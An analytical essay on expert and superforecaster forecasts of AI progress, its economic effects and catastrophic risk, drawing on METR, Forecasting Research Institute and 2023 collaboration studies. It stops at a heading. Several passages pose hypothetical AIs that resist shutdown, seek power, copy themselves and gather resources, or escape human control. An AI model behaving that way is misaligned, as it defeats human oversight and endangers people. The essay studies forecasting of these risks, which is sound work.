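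The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, reports these results in a slightly misleading way. It gives the two overall medians correctly but then says that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" under the month-long assumption, which is true only of the superforecasters.

The assumption is much less hypothetical than in 2025. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years. METR reported in April 2026 that AI agents could complete some coding tasks that take weeks, though coding to a set goal is narrower than open-ended research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence on three of four measures that progress has sped up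 since 2023. Those measures differ from effective compute, so the result doesn't show that the threefold acceleration has begun.

### Whether faster progress would transform society

Participants in the pilot also estimated the chances of four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, which the researchers chose as signs of explosive growth or severe instability. The median expert gave each event more than an 18% chance, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups gave much higher forecasts when they assumed that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but the gap between them did not close.

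METR notes that the relative changes were similar in the two groups, but equal relative increases widen the gap in percentage points. If assuming faster progress doubled everyone's forecast, an expert's would rise from 18% to 36% and a superforecaster's from 0.5% to 1%, widening the gap from 17.5 to 35 percentage points.

The superforecasters' initial forecasts also limited how far they could raise their estimates when told to assume faster progress. Someone who gives a threefold acceleration an 8% chance and one of these events a 0.5% chance can't consistently put the event above about 6% if the acceleration happens. The experts put it above 18% before they assumed anything.

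That limit is much looser for a tenfold acceleration, which is less likely. Someone who gave the acceleration a 1% chance could put the event's probability as high as 50% if the acceleration happened and still be consistent. Even so, the superforecasters stayed well below the experts, which suggests they had other reasons for their low forecasts.

In their explanations, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and expected this to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were divided on whether it had arrived. They also doubted that it would have such effects, because of technical and physical barriers and because people would intervene. Some of the remaining gap may therefore exist because the participants pictured different scenarios.

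There were so few participants that one different recruit could have changed a median noticeably, so the exact figures deserve little weight. METR warns that some of the results are fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude, and that the experts don't represent AI specialists in general. Only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science. The near-agreement at 20.5% and 18% could easily be luck. The gap on the extreme events is harder to attribute to one or two unusual people, since the medians differed by a factor of at least 36 on all four questions.

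### The same three futures for the US economy

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, covered ordinary economic outcomes. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. About half of the AI experts worked for AI companies and the rest studied AI policy. The survey took eight hours on average, and most of the 4,866 experts contacted didn't take part. The researchers weighted the economists' answers so that the respondents matched the invited economists in experience and location.

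Participants read descriptions of three levels of AI ability in 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
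- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days and outperform every freelance software engineer, paralegal and clerical worker. Robots can help in any home or factory.

The descriptions covered what AI could do, and participants were free to assume that regulation or slow adoption would delay its use. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Participants then estimated how likely each description was to be the best match for the world in 2030. The groups' average answers were close:

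| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Individuals differed much more than these averages. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress less than about a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. In another survey with equivalent questions, the superforecaster who writes the blog Bayesian Investor gave rapid progress a 49% chance and slow progress 3%.

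Participants also forecast the economy as if each scenario had come true. The next table gives their median forecasts of average annual growth in US output from 2045 to 2049 and of labor force participation at the start of 2050. Participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, was 62.6% in early 2025.

| Group | Growth: slow | Growth: moderate | Growth: rapid | Participation: slow | Participation: moderate | Participation: rapid |
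|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 59.7% | 59.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 59.1% | 58.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 58.0% |

The forecasts for 2030 follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. The groups' medians for annual growth from 2025 to 2029 ranged from 2.0% to 2.3% with slow progress, 2.6% to 3.0% with moderate progress, and 3.3% to 3.7% with rapid progress. Their medians for participation ranged from 61.5% to 62.1% with slow progress, 60.7% to 61.7% with moderate progress, and 59.0% to 60.2% with rapid progress.

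Assuming rapid AI progress revealed a disagreement between economists and AI experts that their overall forecasts had mostly hidden. Without assuming any scenario, the median economist expected growth of 2.5% in the late 2040s and the median AI expert expected 3.0%. When both groups assumed rapid progress, the gap between their medians grew from 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves more than the economists did. Under rapid progress, the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts ran from 3.1% to 10%, compared with 3.0% to 4.5% for the economists.

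Even so, the median forecast in every group was far below the growth of around 30% a year that some researchers have discussed. The economists' median of 3.5% is below the 4.06% average from 1951 to 1973. Many economists argued that electricity, cars and personal computers had taken decades to raise productivity. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, an aging population and political conflict. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, the fifth of respondents who expected the most growth by 2030 tended to think scientific breakthroughs would outweigh all these obstacles.

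### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

In a 2025 essay, Tom Cunningham reviewed forecasts of AI and growth and concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought forecasters differed mainly over how quickly AI would improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variance of their participants' forecasts, which is the average squared distance from the mean. This let them compare disagreement between people with each person's own uncertainty, which the likelihood and within-scenario gaps between two people leave out.

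The calculation has four steps:

1. Participants gave a middle forecast, plus a low and a high one that they thought the result had a 10% chance of falling below or above. They did this overall and for rapid progress. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each set of answers, using a normal, or bell-shaped, curve for growth.
2. A consistent person's overall curve is a mixture of their curve for rapid progress and their curve for everything else. The researchers used this to work out what each participant must expect if progress isn't rapid, treating slow and moderate progress as one scenario.
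3. They pooled the curves. In effect, they picked a scenario at random according to its average probability, then a forecaster, and then an outcome from that forecaster's curve. Forecasters counted for more in scenarios they considered likelier.
4. They split the variance of the pooled outcomes into four parts.

If Y is the outcome, R is whether progress is rapid, I is the forecaster, E is an average and V is a variance, the split is:

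V[Y] = E[V[Y|R, I]] + E[V(E[Y|R, I] | R)] + E[V(E[Y|R] | I)] + V(E[E[Y|R] | I])

In order, the four terms measure:

- how uncertain each forecaster is about the outcome within a scenario;
- how much forecasters disagree about the outcome within a scenario;
- how uncertain each forecaster is about which scenario will happen;
- how much forecasters disagree about which scenario is likely.

Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance, and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. If each forecast is weighted by the probability its forecaster gives the scenario, the average is 7.6% with rapid progress and 2.24% without it, a difference of 5.36 percentage points.

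The last term depends on the variance of A and B's probabilities for rapid progress. Each probability is 15 percentage points from their average of 25%, so the variance is 0.15², or 0.0225. Multiplying by 5.36² gives 0.65, about 11% of the total variance of 6.05. Their disagreement within the scenarios contributes only 0.19, or 3%, and the rest is uncertainty. So A and B disagree mainly about whether rapid progress will happen, as Cunningham would expect.

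The economists in the survey were very different from this pair:

| Forecasts | Uncertainty within scenarios | Disagreement within scenarios | Uncertainty about which scenario | Disagreement about which scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pair | 7.8% | 3.1% | 78.4% | 10.7% |
| Growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Participation, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
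| Participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |

For growth in 2030, disagreement within the scenarios was about 50 times as large as disagreement about which scenario was likely. The result was similar for unemployment, household income and wealth inequality. Across all groups and outcomes, disagreement about which scenario was likely accounted for at most 0.8% of the variance. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts differ mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less over whether it will arrive.

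More than four-fifths of the variance in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement among them. This balance depends on the questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey, LEAP, in which uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the variation in experts' forecasts about AI.

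### How much the result depends on the method

Disagreement about how likely each scenario is accounts for a small share of the disagreement about growth, partly because economists expected rapid progress to have modest effects. Their pooled growth forecasts for 2030 were only about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it. If one economist thinks rapid progress is 10% likely and another thinks it is 50% likely, that difference changes expected growth by just 0.4 points. If they all expected rapid progress to bring 30% growth, the same difference would change expected growth far more.

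Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides a large disagreement about AI progress, since economists differed most over how likely slow progress was. The calculation counts any resulting disagreement about growth as disagreement within a scenario, but the effect is probably modest. If every economist accepted the median growth forecasts for 2030 of 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress, and they disagreed only about which scenario was more likely, that would account for roughly 2% of the variance. Counting that 2% as disagreement over which scenario will happen would still leave about 14% for disagreement within the scenarios.

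The 2050 forecasts have a more serious problem because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. Two economists who both assume moderate progress by 2030 may disagree about whether AI will surpass people by 2040, and the calculation counts this as a disagreement about economics. That may be one reason the within-scenario share for participation rises from 11.6% in 2030 to 39.7% in 2050. The 2030 results are therefore better evidence against Cunningham's view.

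The researchers also had to discard inconsistent answers, in which participants' overall forecasts were too narrow given the chance they assigned to rapid progress. They write that this affected 11% to 21% of economists' forecasts, depending on the question, though their table shows about 6% to 16%. For the public, the share was as high as 42%. They also acknowledge that participants may have pictured different abilities under the same label, but think this had a limited effect.

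In February 2026, the researchers gave LEAP's members a shorter version of the survey, and the results support the main finding. The median economist in this group gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the main survey's figure, yet the median overall forecast of growth by 2030 was the same 2.5%. These were different economists, so the comparison doesn't show how anyone's forecast would change if they became more confident in rapid progress. But the similar forecasts are unsurprising, since raising the chance from 10% to 20% should add only about a tenth of a percentage point to expected growth.

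The median computer scientist in LEAP gave rapid progress a 15% chance, slightly lower than the median economist did, but expected it to have larger effects. Assuming rapid progress, the computer scientists expected growth of 5.0% by 2030, while the economists expected 3.0%. For participation in 2050, the computer scientists' median was 50% and the economists' was 55%.

Cunningham could still be right about a different group of people. Karger and colleagues say their survey may have missed those in the AI industry who expect the fastest progress, and that even the rapid scenario may fall short of what they expect. Comparing them with a typical economist could reveal a large disagreement about AI itself. The variance calculation describes the people who took the survey, so its result would change with a different mix of participants.

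### What the results suggest about catastrophic risk

Both studies suggest that people who agreed on how capable AI will be would still disagree widely about its consequences. In the pilot, experts disagreed with superforecasters, while in the economic study most of the disagreement was within each group. The 2023 project found a similar disagreement when it asked directly about existential catastrophe. If evaluators found dangerous autonomous abilities, the median worrier would put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and the median skeptic would put it at no more than about 1%.

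But people's reasons for expecting modest economic effects don't all apply to catastrophe. Economists relied heavily on slow adoption, because businesses take years to reorganize around a new technology. An AI system that escaped human control wouldn't need businesses to adopt it, so someone could accept the economists' argument and still be a worrier. Physical obstacles and human intervention are more relevant to both economic effects and catastrophe. The superforecasters in the pilot cited them as reasons to doubt extreme events, and the skeptics of 2023 similarly argued that killing everyone would be very hard and that people would respond to danger.

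Growth forecasts also reveal little about how likely people think a catastrophe is. Someone who gave extinction by 2050 a 25% chance could still give a middle forecast of 4% growth, because the middle forecast hardly reflects the worst outcomes. Their low forecast, however, should reflect those outcomes. With rapid progress, the median AI expert thought there was only a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would be below 2.3%. Anyone who thought there was more than a 10% chance that rapid progress would have destroyed the economy by then should have given a much lower figure. Either most of these experts were not that worried, or they answered as if the economy would survive.

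Some participants did raise the possibility. One economist wrote that humanity might lose control of AI in the rapid scenario, which could destroy most of civilization and reduce growth to zero. The Forecasting Research Institute lists existential risk among the extreme outcomes that economists mentioned, along with war and social collapse. It also reports that some who expected high growth thought US output might stop being a meaningful measure, or that the country might no longer exist. These comments don't show how likely the participants thought the risk was.

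The AI experts in the economic study don't seem to share the expectations of the 2023 worriers. The median worrier in 2023 gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by at least 15% in some year up to 2070. In the economic study, even assuming rapid AI progress, the median AI expert gave only a 10% chance that US growth would average more than 9.3% in the late 2040s. The questions cover different places and periods, and high growth is easier to reach in a single year than as a five-year average. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat the study's AI experts as representative of the worriers.

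The pilot's question about disasters on the scale of COVID-19 is the closest to the dispute about catastrophe. Anyone who doubts that faster AI progress would cause even one such disaster will also doubt that it would cause human extinction over the same period. The pilot is therefore more relevant than the economic study to the argument between skeptics and worriers, even though it had only 18 participants. A larger version that also collected each person's forecast of existential catastrophe could show whether the people who disagree about COVID-scale disasters also disagree about existential catastrophe.

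If the disagreement is mainly about consequences, better tests of what AI can do will resolve only part of it. Studies of what people accomplish with AI may help more. For example, a group called Active Site ran a randomized trial of whether access to language models helped novices do molecular biology in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters' and experts' forecasts of biological risk fell within a notably narrower range after they learned the trial's results and saw one another's forecasts. The trial's results alone may not explain the narrowing, since seeing the other forecasts could also have contributed.

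## Whether both sides picture the same scenario

When skeptics and worriers disagree about a scenario, this is evidence that they disagree about its consequences only if they imagined the same scenario. Any description leaves out most details of the future. Readers fill them in from what they already believe about AI, and those beliefs differ between skeptics and worriers.

### One question, two events

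Alex Lawsen, who commented on the report of the 2023 collaboration, raised the concern that the two sides may picture different events when they make conditional forecasts. If a question tells them to assume that an AI resists being shut down, a worrier may think of a system that holds out against powerful governments, while a skeptic may think of an incident that only technically meets the criteria. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that the two could then seem to disagree about how much the event should change their forecasts, even if they would react the same way to any actual event.

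For example, suppose a worrier and a skeptic would both put the chance of catastrophe at 30% after an alarming case and 2% after a trivial one. The worrier thinks three-quarters of the cases that would count as the event are alarming, and the skeptic thinks one in twenty are. Assuming the event happens, the worrier's forecast is then 23% and the skeptic's is 3.4%. The gap of almost 20 percentage points comes entirely from their disagreement about which kind of case is likelier, so it would be wrong to read it as a disagreement about the consequences. Neither forecaster has made a mistake, because the question covers both kinds of case and a forecaster should average over them.

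Some of the project's real questions were just as broad. One was whether developers would try to disable an AI that had cost at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior". Qualifying behaviors ranged from opening a bank account on its own initiative to seizing control of weapons. If this happened, the median worrier would put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and the median skeptic at 0.2%. We can't tell from these figures whether either was picturing the milder or the more serious behaviors.

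Participants pictured different events, judging by their comments on the question about dangerous autonomous abilities. Ash, a skeptic, could imagine models meeting the conditions "in an underwhelming way". Blake thought the question was mainly about whether evaluators could pressure a model into worrying behavior in tests, and would have given a far lower probability if the model had to act unprompted in the real world. Kim imagined a self-spreading AI virus, but said much depended on whether the result was real or a model had only passed some researchers' toy threshold.

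Their forecasts fit these pictures. Blake thought a positive finding was much more likely than Kim did but would hardly react to it, while Kim would be greatly alarmed. This contrast is partly arithmetic, because a skeptic who would be very alarmed by an event has to consider it improbable. But Blake could have consistently given a figure as high as 1.3%, and gave 0.22%.

Lawsen's objection probably doesn't explain most of the gap between the camps. The question about a year-long war between major powers left little room for a technicality, yet the camps' median forecasts given such a war still differed by a factor of 200. They may have imagined different wars, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

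People can also seem to agree while picturing different scenarios. Both camps thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among skeptics and 88% among worriers. But some skeptics expected that many important tasks in the remaining domains would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that AI's physical abilities would lag behind its mental ones. A worrier who gives the same 90% may be expecting a much more powerful AI.

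### What an event causes and what it reveals

Two people who picture the same event can still answer different questions about it. One may take "if C happens" to mean the effect of C alone, while the other includes everything that C's occurrence would suggest about the world. Their answers can be far apart, for example when C is new AI regulation.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI becomes alarming over the next few years. If it does, the risk of catastrophe is 40% without regulation and 30% with it. If it doesn't, the risk is 4% without regulation and 3% with it. Regulation cuts the risk by a quarter either way. But governments are more likely to act if they are frightened, so regulation passes in 80% of the alarming futures and 20% of the others.

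| | Risk with regulation | Risk without regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the rules alone | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Everything their passage would reveal | 20.1% | 7.5% |

In the top row, the chance of alarming AI is 30% whether or not the rules pass. In the bottom row, it rises to 63% on learning that the rules have passed and falls to about 10% on learning that they haven't. Both rows come from one consistent set of beliefs. A legislator who read the bottom row as the policy's effect would conclude that regulation increases the risk.

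When the project asked about US regulation, all eleven worriers said they would be less worried if the government adopted at least five of twelve proposed policies. Their median forecast was 18% if it did and about 28% if it didn't. Six skeptics would also be less worried, and the other five wouldn't change their forecasts. Participants may have expected the rules themselves to reduce risk, but they could also have taken their passage as a reassuring sign that governments are competent and paying attention. The forecasts alone can't separate these two reasons.

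### Disasters that alarm or reassure

The question about escalating "warning shots" combined both problems. It required AI to cause one disaster that killed at least 10,000 people or did at least $1 billion of damage, and then, within three years, another that killed at least 100,000 or did at least $10 billion of damage. Two expensive cyberattacks that killed nobody could qualify. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues summarize the question as being about AIs that "kill large, increasing numbers of people", which leaves out disasters that qualify on damage alone.

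Such disasters would show that AI was dangerous and badly controlled, but they might also frighten governments into acting. This may be why the worriers' median forecast after the disasters fell from 37% in the ten-minute version to 17% in the one-hour version.

More time to think is only one possible reason for the reversal, because the longer version also came with clarifications. AI drones in the war in Ukraine would not count, because similar violence could have happened without them, but a terrorist's bioweapon would count if AI had made it much more dangerous. Falls in share prices would not count as damage. The clarifications ruled out some interpretations, but they still put an AI acting on its own in the same category as a person misusing one, and the two could have very different implications for the future.

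The groups were also very small. Six of the eight worriers who answered the short version would have become more worried, compared with three of the seven who answered the long one. A few different answers or respondents could have reversed the median. Although the result is good evidence that these forecasts are unstable, it only weakly supports the idea that careful thought makes disasters seem reassuring.

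### When a precise measure leaves the world vague

The METR pilot used a more exact condition, a tripling in the speed of AI progress. Its definition of effective compute specified that a team using the older algorithms would get about three months to adapt them to the extra computing power. Yet the experts generally took the tripling to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. METR acknowledges that some participants' explanations suggested they had interpreted the concepts differently, despite the effort put into the wording.

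The definition settled how to score the question, but not what society would look like if the answer was yes. Forecasters need the scoring rule to predict whether progress will triple in speed. To predict whether energy use would then double within a year, they also need some idea of what the AI can do, which they can't infer from a growth factor. People can therefore imagine different worlds even when a condition passes the clairvoyance test.

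### Choosing the closest of three futures

Written scenarios describe abilities directly, but they also have problems. In 2025, members of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for reality. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected to the choice of scenarios and to how the institute reported the answers.

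The institute had announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and develop new cures for cancer, and a 28% chance of slow progress. But a scenario can be the best match of the three without coming true. "Slow" would be the closest even if AI stopped improving in 2025, and "rapid" might be the closest if AI did most of what that description says but never cured a cancer. Both figures therefore include some futures with less progress than the scenario describes.

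The 2026 economic study also asked how likely each of its three scenarios was to be the best match, so the probabilities add up to 100%. If a participant then pictures the full rapid description when forecasting growth, they are considering a narrower set of futures than the one they gave a probability to. When researchers combine the probabilities with the conditional forecasts, the participant's forecasts may look inconsistent or suggest a larger effect of AI than the participant expects.

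Bouchard later added that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A forecaster who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" would answer 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure of that share. Bouchard also imagines a forecaster who gives a 51% chance to an unmistakable explosion in AI abilities by 2030 and a 49% chance to no meaningful progress. The whole panel would choose "rapid" if the explosion happened, and nobody would if there were no meaningful progress. The expected share for "rapid" is then 51%, but the most likely share is 100%, and it isn't obvious which number the forecaster should write down.

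The two kinds of number match only under special conditions. If the panel is certain to be unanimous and forecasters report the average share they expect, each answer equals the probability that the panel will choose that scenario. If the panel is likely to be divided, the numbers differ. For example, a forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and most of the rest will choose "moderate" would answer 23% for "rapid" but give it no chance of winning the vote.

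Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied in a personal capacity and agreed that the results should have mentioned the "best match" wording. Murphy defended treating the answers as probabilities and said that asking people to predict the panel's verdict made it possible to reward accuracy. Murphy also argued that "best match" already covered progress slower than the slow scenario, that other survey questions covered a wider range, and that adding more scenarios would tire participants and make their answers worse.

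By December 2, 2025, the institute had changed both the report and its online announcement to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard credited another critic, who writes as titotal, with persuading the institute that it had made an error. The new wording describes the answers correctly, but we still don't know what probabilities the panelists would have given if asked for them.

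Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario was too ambitious, and that offering it as the minimum might push people toward expecting more progress. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, doubted this. He thought that a strong bias would have affected the survey's other questions too, and that most respondents evidently didn't find the slow scenario wildly off as a minimum. Bouchard answered that you can't tell from one version of a question how much its wording matters. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date by which AI had a 50% chance of outperforming people was 2047 when the question was about all "tasks" and 2116 when it was about all "occupations". Those are arguably different things, but the 69-year gap surprised the researchers who ran the survey.

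The institute could test for this bias by giving half the panel a version with a fourth scenario in which AI barely improves. If few people chose it and the other answers kept their proportions, Bouchard's worry would be unfounded. Murphy said LEAP was testing the effects of framing, but did not say whether it was running this comparison.

People in the exchange also read the same description of the slow scenario, including its requirements on cost and reliability, in incompatible ways. Bouchard thought it described artificial general intelligence or something close to it, while Murphy reported that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. At least for software, the scenario's day-long freelance jobs now look modest, because AI agents can complete some coding tasks that take weeks.

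Bouchard suggests several reasons for such misunderstandings. One reader may think that AI can "write a novel" if it produces any text of the right length, while another requires a novel that people want to read. One may accept an 80% success rate, while another expects the near-perfect reliability of a professional. Readers may also differ over whether the listed abilities are the only ones AI has or a few examples among thousands.

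### How detail distorts probability

Adding detail may help everyone picture the same scenario, but each added detail can only make the scenario less likely, even if it makes the story more convincing. People easily miss this, as the "bank teller and active feminist" problem shows. If a description lists ten abilities, each 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance of getting all ten is about 11%. Real abilities tend to arrive together, so the true figure would be higher, but a page-long scenario will almost never come true in every detail. Asking which scenario best matches what happens avoids this problem, but it lets people picture different things again.

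Breaking a possibility into parts can also raise the probability people give it. In Tetlock's earlier research, political experts who worked through detailed scenarios for a country's future gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Each scenario seemed plausible while they were thinking about it, and they didn't lower the probabilities of the others enough. Making the answers add up to 100% corrects the total but not necessarily the shares. If a survey split rapid progress into two scenarios and left slow progress as one, rapid progress would probably receive a larger share than if it were a single scenario.

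Breaking an outcome into necessary steps usually makes it seem less likely. Teshi, a worrier in the 2023 project, noticed that skeptics multiplied the probabilities of the steps to extinction, while worriers multiplied those of the steps to survival. Teshi called the first approach "default-success" reasoning and the second "default-failure".

Suppose a skeptic lists five steps required for extinction, a worrier lists five required for survival, and each gives every step a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The skeptic concludes that extinction is 8% likely, and the worrier concludes that survival is 8% likely. These estimates can't both be right, so at least one side has treated a step as necessary when there are other ways to reach the same outcome. A scenario written as a chain of failures or successes also assumes that every step is necessary, so it matters which camp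 writes it.

### What better wording can repair

Survey designers can solve some of these problems. They can ask separately about a laboratory finding and about a model that acts unprompted, and tell respondents whether to consider only an event's effects or also everything it would reveal. They can ask for probabilities directly and include a scenario with almost no progress. They can also ask people to describe what they pictured before anyone compares their estimates.

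Conversation can reveal differences in what people picture that a scenario's wording doesn't address. In one thread, Pascal, a worrier, asked why skeptics considered AI so much more likely to kill 60% of humanity than to kill nearly everyone. Pascal assumed that an AI able to kill 60% would wait until it could kill nearly everyone. Ike, a skeptic, replied that such a powerful system would have no reason to hunt down the survivors. Pascal then realized that they had been answering different questions: "I'd been trying to hold intent constant". Pascal had imagined a more capable AI with the same aims, while Ike had imagined its aims changing as it became more capable. Kim later sided with Ike, arguing that the more powerful an AI was, the less it would need to exterminate people.

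Clarifying the scenario doesn't always remove the disagreement. A moderator suspected that Blake would be unmoved by abilities that evaluators had deliberately drawn out, so the moderator proposed an event in which an AI told to do something harmless, such as making a dinner reservation, would start copying itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. Blake called this only "somewhat useful". Blake already thought some real-world danger of this kind was plausible, and believed that a limited incident might even reduce the risk by raising the alarm. Proof of actual physical harm would raise Blake's forecast a little, and continuing or growing harm would raise it further, though not radically, because extinction within 77 years was such a high bar. By then, the two had a fairly specific event in mind, and Blake's low forecast no longer depended on a technicality.

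Rosenberg and colleagues expect better wording to reduce but not eliminate the problem Lawsen identified. The more precisely a scenario specifies what an AI wants, what it can do and whether people can stop it, the harder it is to misunderstand. But skeptics and worriers mainly disagree about these points, so a scenario that settled all of them would leave little to forecast.

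## Whether forecasters change their minds when the assumed event happens

A conditional forecast is partly a prediction of what the forecaster will think if the event happens. A forecaster may react far more strongly than they expected, like the person in Carlsmith's GPT-6 example. If people predict their own reactions badly, two people who agree about a scenario today may disagree if it happens.

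A good test would be to ask people how an event would change their forecasts, wait for the event to happen, and then ask the same people for new forecasts. None of the exercises described so far included all of these steps with skeptics and worriers, but several included some of them.

### Policy news in the spring of 2023

During Rosenberg and colleagues' two-month project, worriers often said that particular policies would hardly affect their forecasts. In the ten-minute round, the median worrier put the risk at 20% if the US government carried out at least four of Luke Muehlhauser's proposals and at 23% if it didn't. Mandatory testing of AI systems made no difference to the median worrier's forecast. Yet three worriers credited policy or public attention when they lowered their forecasts, one of them from 60% to 30%, although the government had not yet adopted the policies in question.

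The mismatch is smaller in the one-hour version of the question, where the worriers' medians were 18% with at least five of the policies and about 28% without them. News that makes a policy seem more likely can also change a forecast before the policy passes. The effect equals the change in the policy's probability multiplied by the difference between the two conditional forecasts. With the one-hour figures, a worrier who became 50 percentage points more confident that at least five of the policies would pass should lower their forecast by about 5 points, the same size as the drop from 25% to 20% that set the worriers' new median.

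A higher chance of the policies can't by itself explain why one worrier's estimate of the risk fell from 60% to 30%. Even someone who went from ruling the policies out to being certain of them would have to think they cut the risk by 30 points. The worrier was probably also responding to what the attention revealed about society.

The project also asked whether at least 15% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll at the start of 2030. The median worrier put the risk at 25% if they did and 20.5% if they didn't. So the typical worrier expected widespread concern to be a sign of higher risk, but some worriers later treated growing concern as encouraging.

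Both reactions may be reasonable, because forecasters have to guess what would cause a hypothetical poll result but usually know the cause once it happens. By 2030, the public might be alarmed because AI had done something terrible. In 2023, concern grew after the release of an impressive model and warnings from researchers, before any disaster.

The comparison is also loose, because it sets a group's median prediction against the reactions of three of its members. A stricter one would match each person's conditional forecasts with how that person's views later changed. Rosenberg and colleagues add that people rarely get feedback on conditional forecasts, so forecasters have had little chance to learn how well they predict their own reactions.

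### How the 2022 forecasts of AI progress turned out

The 2022 tournament didn't ask participants how they would react to its near-term results, but it did record how surprising each result should have been to them. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had answers. Four concerned AI's performance on tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects; QuALITY, questions about long passages of text; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

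| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But a single mistake about the general pace of progress would throw off all four forecasts, so the evidence favors the experts by much less than that, though still clearly.

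The experts did not have this advantage on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

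In both fields, experts expected more progress than superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI, which advanced quickly, and less accurate about climate technology, which didn't. The AI experts may have understood something that the superforecasters missed, or people who work on a technology may simply tend to expect a lot from it, and in AI those expectations happened to be closer to the truth. Two climate questions and four AI questions are too few to distinguish these explanations.

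Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The result helps explain why it is so hard to persuade skeptics to drop their starting assumption that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption gives good forecasts on most questions, and people who rely on it can be badly wrong about AI without much effect on their overall scores.

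Accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to participants' estimates of long-term risk. A worrier can fairly object that most of the questions were about other subjects, so the score isn't the right test of someone's judgment about AI. But a score based only on AI benchmarks would measure only how well people had predicted AI's abilities, and skeptics and worriers disagree at least as much about what those abilities would lead to. Superforecasters could therefore be right about AI's dangers even if they were wrong about how fast it would progress.

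Rosenberg and colleagues raise the same problem about their own questions, most of which resolve in 2030. It will then be clearer which camp made better short-run forecasts, but the researchers leave open how much that should affect anyone's trust in either camp's estimates for 2100.

### A recorded bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

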